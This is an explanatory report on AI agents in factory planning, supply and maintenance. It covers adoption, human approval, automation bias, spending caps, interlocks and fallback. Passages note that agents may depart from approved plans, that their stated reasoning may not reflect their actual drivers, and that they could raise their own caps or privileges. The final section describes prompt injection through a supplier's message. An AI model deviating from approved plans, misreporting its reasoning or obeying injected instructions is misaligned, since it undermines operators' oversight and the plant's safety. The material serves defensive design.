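Another Aera customer, the food-ingredients company Kerry Group, may have gone further. Gartner's *Fast ROI with Agentic Decision Intelligence* (2026), a conference session description, credits Kerry's system with automating thousands of inventory decisions and reducing supply-chain risk by millions of dollars, but gives no baseline. The software may not have carried out those decisions alone, since Aera Technology says its platform either executes an action or sends it to a person, depending on the customer's settings. Aera Technology (2026) also counts more than 50 million "digitized" decisions, but it offers every type from advised to fully automated, so the total shows little about autonomy.

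Renault monitors its deliveries with software from other companies. According to Renault Group's *Artificial Intelligence in logistics*, the carmaker needs more than 100,000 different parts from more than 4,000 direct suppliers. A system from Shippeo compares each shipment's expected arrival with the time when the plant will run out of that part. If the plant will run short of seals at 10:00 on Thursday and the truck is expected at 14:00, the system raises an alert. It then recommends actions with their estimated costs, and users choose among them. Shippeo says that Renault has significantly reduced rush shipments, line stops and unfinished vehicles, but gives no figures.

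A second system at Renault, from Prewave, warns of strikes, extreme weather, cyberattacks and financial trouble at suppliers. Prewave claims the system reduced the impact of major crises by up to 40%. This figure also comes from the seller, and it depends on an estimate of how bad each crisis would have been without the warning.

On the six-degree scale, the systems compare as follows:

| System | Area | Degree | Status |
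|---|---|---|---|
| Prewave at Renault | Supply | Informs | In use |
| Shippeo at Renault | Supply | Recommends | In use |
| Siemens Erlangen | Scheduling | Recommends | Described by NVIDIA, extent of use unclear |
| Foxconn MoMClaw | Operations and maintenance | Recommends | In development alongside live production |
| Plataine | Scheduling | Acts after approval | Product, no named plant |
| Aera at Avantor | Supply | Acts after approval, but emails suppliers alone | In use |
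| Advantech | Energy | Acts within limits or with no routine review | In use |

The table has no confirmed case of a recent agent acting on decisions about jobs or purchases without approval. Such systems may well exist, since companies have little reason to publish their approval settings. Older, simpler software has long acted without approval in narrow tasks. At DaimlerChrysler, for example, software representing each workpiece auctioned its operations.

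### Surveys and forecasts of adoption

Adoption figures vary widely because surveys measure different things. Deloitte cites a 2025 IBM study in which more than half of supply-chain executives "report deploying AI agents to automate workflows". That wording would include an agent that files invoices. Accenture's research used a stricter test and found that a quarter of firms had begun to introduce autonomous capabilities, according to Verdict's *Accenture, Aera Technology partner to advance AI-driven supply chains*. The median supply chain scored 16% on a scale from fully manual to fully autonomous. This score measures maturity, not the share of decisions that software makes.

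Accenture's figures are more useful here than the IBM figure, but Verdict gives no sample size for them, and Accenture has invested in Aera and sells related services. The figures probably come from the 2024 survey that Aera Technology's *From Automation to Autonomy* mentions. If so, they predate most of the systems described above. Neither the IBM figure nor Accenture's shows how many companies let an agent reschedule production or buy parts without approval.

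Forecasts need the same careful reading. IDC's *Agentic AI in Asia/Pacific Manufacturing* (2026) predicts that by 2027 more than 40% of manufacturers with a production scheduling system will add AI "to start enabling autonomous processes". The prediction leaves out plants that schedule on paper or in spreadsheets, and an upgrade that only recommends changes could still count. Gartner, which Deloitte also cites, expects half of cross-functional supply-chain software to use agents that carry out decisions autonomously by 2030. That forecast describes what the software will be able to do, and customers who buy it can still require human approval for every decision.

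IDC finds that many manufacturers in the Asia-Pacific region are still at an early stage, using AI to summarise documents or to support decisions that people make within a single department. It advises them to start with a line or product family whose schedule is often disrupted, keep people supervising the agent, and give it more authority to make decisions as its performance improves.

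## Human approval and supervision

Avantor's planners approve each stock transfer before the software creates a transport order. Such approval protects a company only if the approver can recognise a bad proposal and stop it, which requires much more than an approval button and a record of who approved.

### Four conditions, tested at 3 a.m.

Supervision is effective if it makes harmful actions less likely. For that, the supervisor has to understand what is happening, be able to judge it, and have the time and authority to act. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on psychology, law and philosophy to reach similar conditions, which are power over the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes staying attentive) and fitting intentions. The need for fitting intentions is easy to forget. A planner whose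 bonus depends on output may know that a job is risky and have time to stop it, but still let it run.

Suppose lathe 4 fails at 3:00 a.m. with a batch of pumps due on a truck at 8:00. The agent proposes moving the batch to lathe 5, where the operator will start changing the tools at 3:15. It sends an approval request to the on-call planner, who is asleep at home.

- The planner does not know enough about what is happening. The phone shows the proposed move, but not that it would delay another customer's order by four hours.
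- The planner cannot judge the move. This week's planner normally works on assembly and has never learned that lathe 5 struggles with this casting.
- There is too little time. Waking up and logging in takes 10 minutes and comparing the orders takes 8, so the answer comes at 3:18.
- The planner lacks authority. Only the sales manager may delay a customer's order, so the planner can reject the move but cannot choose a better plan. Sterz and colleagues call an option that makes no real difference a pseudo-option.

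Any one of these gaps makes the approval worthless. A longer deadline, for example, would not help a planner who cannot see the second order. The plant could improve the screen and the call list, but it might do better to make the decision earlier. At four in the afternoon, when all four conditions hold, the regular planner and the sales manager can agree which lots may move to lathe 5 overnight and which orders may slip. The agent can then act at 3:00 a.m. without waking anyone.

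### The argument for removing routine approval

The argument for letting agents act without routine approval has three premises:

1. Waiting for approval costs production time.
2. People overreact, and their changes often make a sound decision worse.
3. When requests keep coming, approval becomes a formality.

If all three hold, approval costs a lot and prevents little. The cost of waiting depends on how urgent the action is. If a stopped machine loses $500 an hour, a 10-minute wait costs about $83, but a proposal about tomorrow's jobs can wait for hours at no cost. Delay is therefore a reason to skip approval only when an action is urgent.

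Even an urgent action may be worth a wait if a mistake would be expensive. Approval pays for itself if:

share of proposals that are bad × share of those the reviewer catches × cost of a bad one > cost of reviewing, waiting and wrongly rejecting good ones

Suppose 2% of proposals are bad and the reviewer catches 39% of them. Each review takes two minutes of the reviewer's time, which costs $2, and causes a delay that costs $83. The reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of the good proposals, at $500 each, which adds about $25 per proposal. Approval then costs about $110 per proposal and is worthwhile only for actions where a mistake would cost more than about $14,000. If the reviewer catches only 10% of bad proposals, the threshold rises to about $55,000. The value of approval depends heavily on how often people catch errors and how often they reject good advice, and researchers have measured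 both.

### Overridden orders and adjusted forecasts

The strongest evidence that people overreact comes from a retailer of replacement car parts. Its software recommended removing poorly selling products from stores, and its buyers overrode more than half of the recommendations. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested whether the buyers were right. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in randomly selected others. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

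The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. A new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from, but the buyers talk to suppliers, who know what car dealers are ordering. Most of the range was older products, where the buyers had no such advantage, and the losses there outweighed the gains on new ones.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele later tried a different division of labour at a spare-parts chain. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants could change the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm, but the algorithm still calculated the result. Profitability was 4.92% higher than with automation alone. The two experiments involved different tasks, so the results do not prove that correcting a forecast is better than overriding a decision, but they do make it the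 more promising arrangement to try first.

Good information does not guarantee a good adjustment. If a forecast is 10 pumps too low and a planner adds 30, the planner was right about the direction but has turned an error of 10 into an error of 20. The appendix to the second experiment expresses the general point as:

variance of the new error = variance of the old error + variance of the adjustment + 2 × covariance of the old error and the adjustment

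An adjustment adds variation of its own, so it has to offset the algorithm's errors enough to outweigh that variation. The merchants' adjustments added a variance of 2,361, but their covariance with the algorithm's errors was −2,065, so the variance of the error fell by about 1,770.

Planners adjust demand forecasts even more freely than buyers override orders. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from supply-chain companies to find out which adjustments improved accuracy. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) described the research earlier in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. The research covered four companies based in Britain, which on average adjusted 75% of their software's forecasts. At the three that were not retailers, the adjustments lowered the average percentage error by only 3.6 points.

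Large forecast adjustments tended to help, probably because few people make one without a good reason. Small ones mostly wasted time. Downward adjustments helped more than upward ones, and more than a third of the upward ones went in the wrong direction, most likely because of optimism. If the three companies had banned upward adjustments, the improvement would have been more than 20 points. Such a ban would be impractical for a plant, because planners should raise the forecast when they learn of a large new order. The plant could instead require evidence for each increase, such as the customer's written commitment.

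Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only slightly more than half of products.

Cutting an order proposed by software can also do harm, especially after a shortage. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examined 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready-made meals in three stores of a European chain. If a product sells out at noon, the sales record covers only half a day's demand. The software allows for the missing sales, but the person ordering may not, and may therefore think the proposed order is too large. Staff were more likely to cut a proposed order after a product had run out. The estimated chance that such a cut would lead to another shortage was 37%, compared with 15% for a cut without a recent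 shortage. A planner could make the same mistake after a demand spike empties a warehouse, because recorded sales can't exceed the stock that was available.

The researchers used 842 cuts from two other stores to estimate what would have happened if the software had blocked some of them:

| Cuts blocked | Number blocked | Number that had led to a shortage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 | 20% |
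| Larger than average | 293 | 43 | 15% |
| Made after a recent shortage | 128 | 51 | 40% |

A rule that blocked cuts made after a recent shortage would have earned about four times what it cost in extra stock, while a rule that blocked small cuts would have lost money. But even the best rule would have blocked 77 cuts that caused no shortage. Warning the person ordering instead might keep more of the useful cuts.

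The most helpful overrides used specific information the software lacked, such as a supplier's news about a new product. The harmful ones came from optimism, reading meaning into random movements, and mistaking sales for demand. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, adds pressure from colleagues and badly designed incentives to these causes. All these studies concern forecasts and stock, mostly in retail, and involve older kinds of software. An agent that can read a supplier's emails may already have some of the information that gave the buyers their advantage. It is still unknown whether people improve or worsen an agent's rescheduling after a breakdown.

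### Automation bias and loss of skill

Buyers who reject half of all recommendations are not approving them by default. The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Workload may help determine which problem a company has. The food manufacturer in Fildes and Goodwin's research adjusted 91% of its forecasts. The retailer, which had four forecasters for more than 26,000 forecasts a week, adjusted about 8%. A consultant also told Fildes and Goodwin that review meetings tend to change the forecasts presented early and accept the later ones with little scrutiny.

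People who supervise AI agents face the same pressure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness. As users get used to confirmation requests, they begin to approve actions without examining them.

To measure how many errors people miss, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (October 2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they caught and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's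 confidence is therefore poor evidence that an agent's proposal is sound.

Time spent was a better guide to whether participants had resolved a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes where they did not, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task immediately after a visible failure and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the participants were programmers, but a factory planner who sees a green tick beside a proposed schedule is in much the same position.

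Beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is a reason to worry that people who supervise agents for a long time may lose the skills they need to do it well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to step in when it fails, but without that routine work they lose the skill and knowledge of the plant they need to step in.

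Suppose a planner used to rebuild the schedule by hand twice a week, but has done it only three times in the two years since the plant began using an agent. If the agent fails during a demand spike, the planner must solve the hardest problem of the year with almost no recent practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents create this kind of problem, and cites studies linking extended use of AI to weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance. It is a position paper, and much of the evidence comes from non-industrial settings, so how fast a factory planner loses skill remains uncertain.

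Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their professional skills. For example, a plant could have planners build one schedule a week without the agent. People tend to agree with a suggestion they see before forming their own view, so planners could choose a machine before seeing the agent's choice, at least for important jobs. Feedback may also help. Participants in the coding experiment resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results, though practice may explain part of the gain.

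Better interface design can only partly improve a dull supervision job. If supervisors go hours without a decision worth making, their attention will drift whatever the screen looks like. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Langer and Baum (2026) followed eight tutors who supervised an AI learning assistant for three months, and distinguish the features of oversight work that interface design can support from those it cannot.

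### The argument for keeping approval

The case for approval also rests on three premises:

1. People know things that are not in the data.
2. An agent's errors can spread before anyone notices them.
3. Somebody has to answer for the result.

The buyers' success with new products supports the claim about knowledge. People can supply some of what they know in advance, as the merchants did when they corrected forecasts, instead of waiting to approve each order. But they can do this only when they realise that what they know is relevant, and sometimes they don't realise it until they see a concrete proposal. For example, a person may not think to record that the loading dock is closed for repairs on Thursday until the agent books a truck for that day.

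*Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes two cases in which pricing software errors spread. Automatic pricing raised the price of a textbook to $23 million. In the other case, thousands of products went on sale for £0.01, and many small sellers lost up to £100,000. A purchasing agent with a faulty rule could likewise repeat its mistake in every order it places.

Having a person approve each order is not necessarily the best safeguard. A buyer who sees thirty reasonable-looking orders of $900 over a week may never add them up, but a few lines of code would. The next section covers spending limits enforced by code. People are more useful for catching errors that nobody thought to write a rule for, and they are more likely to notice those errors in a summary of the week's purchases than in thirty separate requests.

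Accountability is a weaker reason for requiring human approval than it looks. If the person who signs off could not have recognised the error, their signature mainly supplies someone to blame. Together, the two arguments support selective approval. People should review the proposals where they may know something the agent does not, and where a mistake would do far more harm than the delay.

### Four hundred proposals a day

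If an agent makes 400 proposals a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 13 hours and 20 minutes. A planner with four hours for this can review only 120, so the plant has to decide which proposals the planner will review.

It could pick them at random. Suppose 8 of the 400 are bad. The chance that a random sample of 120 misses all 8 is only about 6%, so sampling is a good way to discover that the agent has a problem. It is a poor way to stop individual errors, since five or six of the eight will usually go through without review. Triage, which means sorting proposals by how much they need attention, aims to do better. Each common method has a blind spot:

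| Proposals sent to a person | A serious error that gets through |
|---|---|
| Those that cost more than $1,000 | A $40 order for seals in the wrong rubber, which later leak in 600 pumps |
| Those that are hard to reverse | Twenty easily reversed moves, each of which delays the same order by half an hour, until it misses its ship |
| Those in which the agent states less than 90% confidence | A work order closed with "99% confidence" although nobody fitted the bearing |

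Among ways to choose which decisions people review, ranking them by the money at stake has the best evidence. In the second spare-parts experiment, the fifth of products that had earned the most the year before accounted for 97% of the net gain from the merchants' adjustments. In three of the lower-earning groups, the adjustments reduced profit. Reviewing only the top fifth would have captured nearly all the benefit with far less work. But that experiment measured profit, and a part's price is a poor guide to the damage it can cause.

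Whether an action can be reversed is a better guide to the damage it could do, provided that somebody notices the mistake in time to reverse it. A wrong repair estimate takes seconds to correct, but in the earlier example of the loose connector, another agent had already spent $600 because of it. Choosing actions for human approval this way can also select too many, since every cut in metal is irreversible.

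The agent's own confidence is the least reliable of the three, because the agent has no sign that anything is wrong when it makes the most dangerous errors. In a stricter version, the software produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has one answer, the software proceeds, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. Sterz and colleagues cite work in which this method made people and software more accurate together on certain tasks. But the chosen probability holds on average for cases like those used to set up the method, and an unusual breakdown may not resemble them.

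Combining the three methods closes some of the gaps, but the $40 order for seals could still pass all of them because it is cheap, the plant can cancel it until delivery, and the agent may assign it high confidence. The planner should keep some time for random checks. If triage selects 90 proposals and the planner draws another 30 at random from the remaining 310, any one hidden error has about a 10% chance of review. An error that recurs daily has about a 64% chance of being reviewed at least once in ten days, although the planner still has to recognise it.

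A plant can also reduce the number of decisions by having planners approve whole plans instead of single actions. One breakdown may produce 60 job moves that make sense only together. If the 400 proposals belong to 25 plans and each plan takes ten minutes to review, the review takes a little over four hours. The planner can also see when twenty small moves all delay the same order. However, an agent may depart from its approved plan, and reviewers may not expect it to. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced programmers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do. Ordinary code should therefore check that each action matches the approved plan.

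Supervision can be even less tied to individual actions. In one arrangement tested in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a classroom experiment, a language model places the orders and a person may give it general guidance every four periods. This is useful when the person knows that a big customer is about to leave, but it does not prevent a disastrous order between those points.

### Who answers for an unreviewed decision

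Suppose the agent moves the lot to lathe 5 at 3:05 without asking anyone, and the other customer's order misses its delivery. Sterz and colleagues argue that power over the outcome, sufficient knowledge and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible. The sleeping planner had neither the knowledge nor any chance to act. The manager who allowed night moves had both when setting the rule, and so is responsible for that choice, including whether anyone had tested how often such moves go wrong. If a technician had entered a careless repair estimate, or the software's seller had concealed a known fault, they would share the moral responsibility, though who has to pay is a separate legal question.

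Clicking "approve" shifts less responsibility to the planner than it might seem. Suppose the request was the 140th of the night and the planner looked at it for three seconds. The planner may deserve some criticism for accepting that workload, but the manager who set it made careful review impossible. Mitchell and colleagues object that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, although developers and employers control most of what makes oversight possible.

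Suppose the agent closes a work order too early. An operator relies on the record, as plant procedure allows, and restarts lathe 4 while a technician still has a hand near the spindle, injuring the technician. Responsibility lies chiefly with whoever decided that a software record was enough to permit a restart, without a lock on the power supply or the technician's own confirmation, regardless of whether a planner approved the repair schedule.

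To tell these cases apart afterwards, a plant needs a record of:

- the data the agent used, with times and version numbers;
- the versions of the model, its instructions and its limits, and who approved them;
- the proposal and any alternatives the agent offered;
- who received the proposal, what the screen showed and how long it was open;
- who approved, changed or rejected it, and why;
- what the equipment or supplier then did, from a source other than the agent.

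An investigator who has the data and their times can distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable one based on a wrong repair estimate. Viewing times and the number of requests per shift help show whether an approver was careless or had an impossible workload. The agent's written explanation is worth keeping too, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect what drove the action. Running the agent again may not resolve this, since it can make a different choice the second time.

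People's reasons for overriding an agent are also easily lost. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded why they adjusted forecasts, but none of the companies Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. A short required field, with choices such as "customer confirmed order" or "machine unsuitable", would take a planner a few seconds to fill in. After a few months, the plant could compare the reasons with the results and see which overrides to encourage.

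## Action limits, fallback and protection against tampering

Action limits are rules outside the agent that block or cap what it may do. They contain the damage from mistakes that good records can only help explain afterwards. A plant also needs a fallback, a simpler procedure that takes over when the agent fails or someone switches it off. How strict the limits should be depends on the action.

### Reversibility, reach and speed

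ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's national cybersecurity centre wrote with five partner agencies, advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. In a factory, the impact depends largely on how far an action reaches, and it also matters how soon the harm begins. Four actions in the pump plant differ widely:

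| Action | Can the plant undo it? | What it affects | When harm begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder tomorrow's jobs on lathe 4 | Yes, until an operator sets up the first job | One machine and the jobs that depend on it | Hours later |
| Cancel Saturday's bearing replacement | Yes, until the bearing fails | The lathe, its jobs and perhaps people nearby | Days later |
| Order 1,000 custom castings that the foundry will not take back | No, once the foundry accepts | The plant's cash and the foundry's production | Weeks later, as the surplus piles up |
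| Raise the lathe's spindle speed | The setting yes, a ruined casting no | The casting, the machine and anyone nearby | Within a second |

The time available to notice a mistake varies just as much. If the maintenance agent wrongly cancels the bearing replacement, a planner who reads the day's cancellations can rebook it at almost no cost. If nobody notices for a week, the repair slips from this Saturday to the next, for an average loss of $6,300 based on the failure estimates used earlier. A daily review is therefore usually fast enough for cancelled maintenance, but a wrong spindle speed can break a tool within a second, so the limit on spindle speed has to apply automatically, before the change.

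The harm from a mistaken order for custom castings develops slowly, but there is little time to prevent it because the order cannot be reversed once sent. The plant can allow more time by holding each of these orders for an hour before sending it, so that it can still be cancelled.

Few plants seem to have sorted their agents' actions in this way. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey for two security vendors in which only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, found that 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems,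 and that respondents were unsure about another 26%. An AI supplier, a cloud host and an automation vendor often each provide part of such a system, and none of them documents what the whole system can do.

### One speed change, five checks

Suppose demand has jumped and the plant lets an agent adjust the speed of lathe 5. At 1,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), each casting takes two minutes to cut and one to load, so the lathe finishes 20 an hour. The agent proposes raising the speed to 1,600 rpm and buying $900 of extra cutting inserts, the replaceable tips that wear out faster at high speed.

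The plant's first protection is to offer the agent only actions valid in the current state. The agent is offered the command to change lathe 5's speed during production, but not while the guard is open or a technician is working on the lathe. In the simulated factory that Köhle and colleagues built, such a filter at one point left the agents only three options: load a plate into the recycling module, move it along the conveyor or add another plate. Valid actions can still be pointless; the orchestrator that alternated between assembly and inspection until time ran out chose only permitted actions. The state can also change after the software offers an action, so the controller has to check that the action is still valid when the command arrives.

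Lathe 5 is in production, so the agent submits its proposed speed of 1,600 rpm. Ordinary code checks the proposal against hard constraints. The chuck, which grips the casting, has a maximum speed of 1,500 rpm, so the code rejects the proposal and returns the reason. The agent tries 1,400 rpm, which passes. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends checking settings from an AI against equipment specifications, just as control systems already check an operator's input. This works only while the specifications are correct. If a technician fits a chuck with a maximum of 1,200 rpm and nobody updates the specifications, the code will still accept 1,400 rpm, which is dangerous for that chuck.

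The next check caps spending and the rate of change. The speed may rise by at most 100 rpm every half hour, which gives a technician time to measure a few castings at each step. Reaching 1,400 rpm would take 90 minutes. The agent has only $700 left under its daily spending cap, so the code blocks the purchase of inserts.

Caps have to cover totals as well as single actions. The thirty orders of $900 in the previous section would each pass a limit of $1,000 per order, but together they cost $27,000. A weekly cap of $10,000 would stop the twelfth order. The cap should count each order when the agent places it, because the invoice may not arrive for a month.

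The plant then simulates the change. At 1,400 rpm, the lathe would turn 24.7 castings an hour, but the inspection station after it can handle only 23. At 1,200 rpm the lathe turns 22.5, so the slower speed reduces output by half a casting an hour and wears the inserts less. The agent chooses 1,200 rpm and $400 of inserts, which is within the spending cap. Köhle and colleagues suggest a stricter version for real factories, in which agents write a whole production program, test it in simulation and give it to an engineer for approval before it runs on any equipment. The agents would then be less able to respond to unexpected faults during production. A simulation also reproduces errors in its data. If the plant's database gives the wrong weight for the casting, the simulated casting will have the wrong weight too.

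The last protection is an interlock, a safety function that works regardless of the quality of the agent's plan. When an operator opens the guard to clear metal chips while the lathe is speeding up, the interlock cuts power to the spindle. It has its own sensor and circuit, and the agent cannot adjust, bypass or reset it. December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they may be too unreliable and can fabricate plausible but false information.

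An interlock gives much less protection if it can fail from the same cause as the agent. Suppose the agent gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the interlock fails one time in 1,000 when needed. If the two failures are independent, they coincide about once in a million hours. If 1% of the dangerous commands come from a cause that also disables the interlock, such as a faulty update to both, the failures coincide about 11 times in a million hours. The next section covers the standards for interlock reliability.

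### When a cap blocks the right order

The chuck's limit comes from its manufacturer, but the plant has to set its own limit on casting orders. It normally orders 500 castings a week, and a manager caps the supply agent at 150% of that, or 750. If the agent tries to order 1,000, the cap blocks the order because it depends only on the quantity. This prevents a costly mistake if the agent overlooked 500 castings already on the way, but it also blocks the correct order if demand has doubled.

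If demand has doubled, the plant is 250 castings short. At $25 for each pump it cannot make, the cap costs $6,250 that week. If the agent made a mistake, the cap keeps out 250 unneeded castings. Standard castings that the plant can use the following week cost $2 each to hold, so the cap saves only $500. Custom castings that nobody else wants might cost $40 each, and then it saves $10,000. Let p be the probability that demand has really doubled and c the cost of a surplus casting. The cap is worthwhile if:

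(1 − p) × c > p × 25, which means p < c / (c + 25)

This threshold is about 7% for the standard castings and 62% for the custom ones. The same 150% cap could be far too tight for one material and sensible for another.

A plant can test a cap on its own past orders before using it. If six of the last 104 weekly orders were above a cap of 750, and five of those six were correct, the cap would have blocked five correct orders to stop one wrong one. This test is less useful for rare events. If demand has not doubled in the past two years, the plant can't use those orders to estimate the harm the cap would do when demand does double.

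A cap based on recent orders rises with demand, but the agent's own mistakes also raise it. If the cap is 150% of last week's order, an agent that always orders the maximum goes from 500 castings a week to 2,531 in four weeks. The Beer Game team avoided this problem by fixing its spending cap in advance.

A better approach is to raise the cap only on confirmed evidence from outside the agent. For example, the plant could set the cap at 750 castings or 110% of what its signed customer orders require, whichever is larger. Signed orders for 1,000 pumps would raise the cap to 1,100, which would allow the order for 1,000 castings but still block one for 1,450. The agent's own forecast does not count as evidence, and the agent must not be able to edit the records of signed orders. ASD's ACSC similarly advises that agents should never change their own privileges.

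Signed orders can also mislead if customers inflate them during a shortage, so the plant could count only those with a deposit or a cancellation fee. The agent can order 750 castings on Monday, without waiting for customers to confirm, and the other 250 on Wednesday, once they have. Only a quarter of the castings then arrive two days late. When those customer orders have shipped, the cap should return to 750.

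Upper limits do not prevent an agent from ordering too little, which was the more common error among leading models in the simulated produce business. The plant therefore also needs a lower limit, such as an alert to a buyer when the inventory position falls below one week of demand.

### Fallback and half-finished changes

Action limits contain the harm from a single action, but if the agent stops working properly, the plant has to run without it. Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. Reasonable triggers are a missed deadline, three rejected proposals in a row, data older than a set age, results that differ sharply from the agent's predictions, and a person pressing stop. CISA advises operators to set such thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and to ensure that every process that uses AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. Because some equipment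 now comes with AI built in, CISA also suggests that the purchase contract give the operator control over switching the AI off.

Switching everything off is not always the safest response. A lathe that stops in the middle of a cut may ruin the casting. Each agent needs a fallback suited to its work:

| Agent | What takes over | State of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | The last accepted schedule, then an earliest-due-date rule | Machines finish their current jobs, and nothing moves to another machine |
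| Maintenance | Fixed service intervals, with alarms sent to a technician | Work orders stay open, and a technician reviews recent cancellations |
| Supply | The ERP system's reorder rule, with large orders sent to a buyer | Accepted orders stand, and unsent ones wait |
| Machine settings | The last settings that an engineer approved | Speeds return to those settings gradually |

The hardest part is often a change that the agent has only partly made. Suppose the scheduling agent fails at 14:07 while moving a lot of 40 castings from lathe 4 to lathe 5. If it records each step before starting it and again after finishing it, staff can compare that record with the plant:

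| Step | Agent's record | What staff find |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the lot from lathe 4's queue | Done | The lot is gone from the queue |
| Add the lot to lathe 5's queue | Sent, no reply | The lot is not in the queue |
| Order a $300 fixture for lathe 5 | Done | The supplier will accept a cancellation until 17:00 |
| Bring the castings to lathe 5 | Not started | The castings are beside lathe 4 |

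The lot is now in neither queue, so no machine will make it unless someone intervenes. A planner who assumed that the second step had worked would not find out until the customer complained. But if the MES had received the command and only the reply had been lost, resending the command could create a second lot of 40. Giving each command a unique number prevents this by letting the MES recognize and ignore a repeat.

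Reversing the move is easiest here, by returning the lot to lathe 4's queue and cancelling the fixture. If an operator had already clamped the first casting in lathe 5, finishing the move would make more sense. In either case, staff should suspend the agent's login first. Otherwise the agent might recover and complete the move after the planner has reversed it.

A person should also decide when the agent resumes control. If it resumed automatically whenever its data recovered, an unreliable network connection could switch it on and off repeatedly. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written mainly for AI developers, similarly recommends checking that containment works before agents resume. The plant's agent should start by reading the current state, because its record from 14:07 is out of date. It could also be limited to making recommendations for its first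 shift.

### The Toyota stoppage of August 2023

A fallback can fail along with the system it is meant to replace. On 29 August 2023, Toyota stopped all 28 lines at its 14 Japanese plants because of a fault in ordinary software for ordering parts. Toyota said the trouble began with regular maintenance of the servers on 27 August. Staff were deleting and reorganising data when the disk ran out of space and the system stopped. The backup ran on the same system and failed in a similar way, so Toyota could not switch to it.

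Toyota restored the system on 29 August by moving the data to a server with more capacity. It planned to restart 25 lines at 12 plants with the first shift the next day, as a temporary measure, and the rest with the second shift. Toyota found no sign of a cyberattack.

A full disk thus stopped car production across a country. A plant that relies on agents could easily repeat the mistake if the supply agent and the ERP reorder rule both read stock levels from one database, because losing that database would disable both the agent and its fallback. A copy of the schedule, the stock list and the open orders on a separate computer, or on paper, would let people keep working for a day or two. The only convincing way to test this fallback is to switch off the main system and work from the copy.

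SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could run safely in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that 15% said yes, 34% partially and 40% did not know. In a smaller sample of security chiefs, all expected operations to continue. Losing central control is much more disruptive than losing a scheduling agent, so these figures probably understate how well plants would cope without an agent. But 68% of the practitioners said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response or create severe operational risk, and a plant that lets an agent do the planning for years may have fewer such people.

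Practice seems to speed recovery. Among organisations that test their plans at least once a year and fully include industrial systems in them, 46% expected to restore their most important facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are self-assessments, and organisations that hold drills may be better run in other ways. SANS recommends that the annual test include the operators who would run the plant by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*.

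### False readings and hidden instructions

An attacker can also cause errors deliberately, without touching the agent itself, by altering its sensor readings. A false vibration reading can make a failing bearing look healthy, so that the maintenance agent postpones the repair, or make a healthy one look worn, so that the agent stops the lathe during a demand spike. This can happen even if the agent's reasoning is sound. The best protection is a second measurement that the attacker would have to falsify separately, such as the motor's current or temperature. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses. A technician standing beside the lathe, for example, can hear a bad bearing.

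Language models are also vulnerable because they receive both instructions and information as text. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a supplier's message about a late delivery might contain text meant to make the agent place an extra order. Filters catch some of these attacks, but ASD's ACSC describes input controls as only a partial remedy. It is safer to assume that the agent will sometimes be fooled and to limit the damage that can result.

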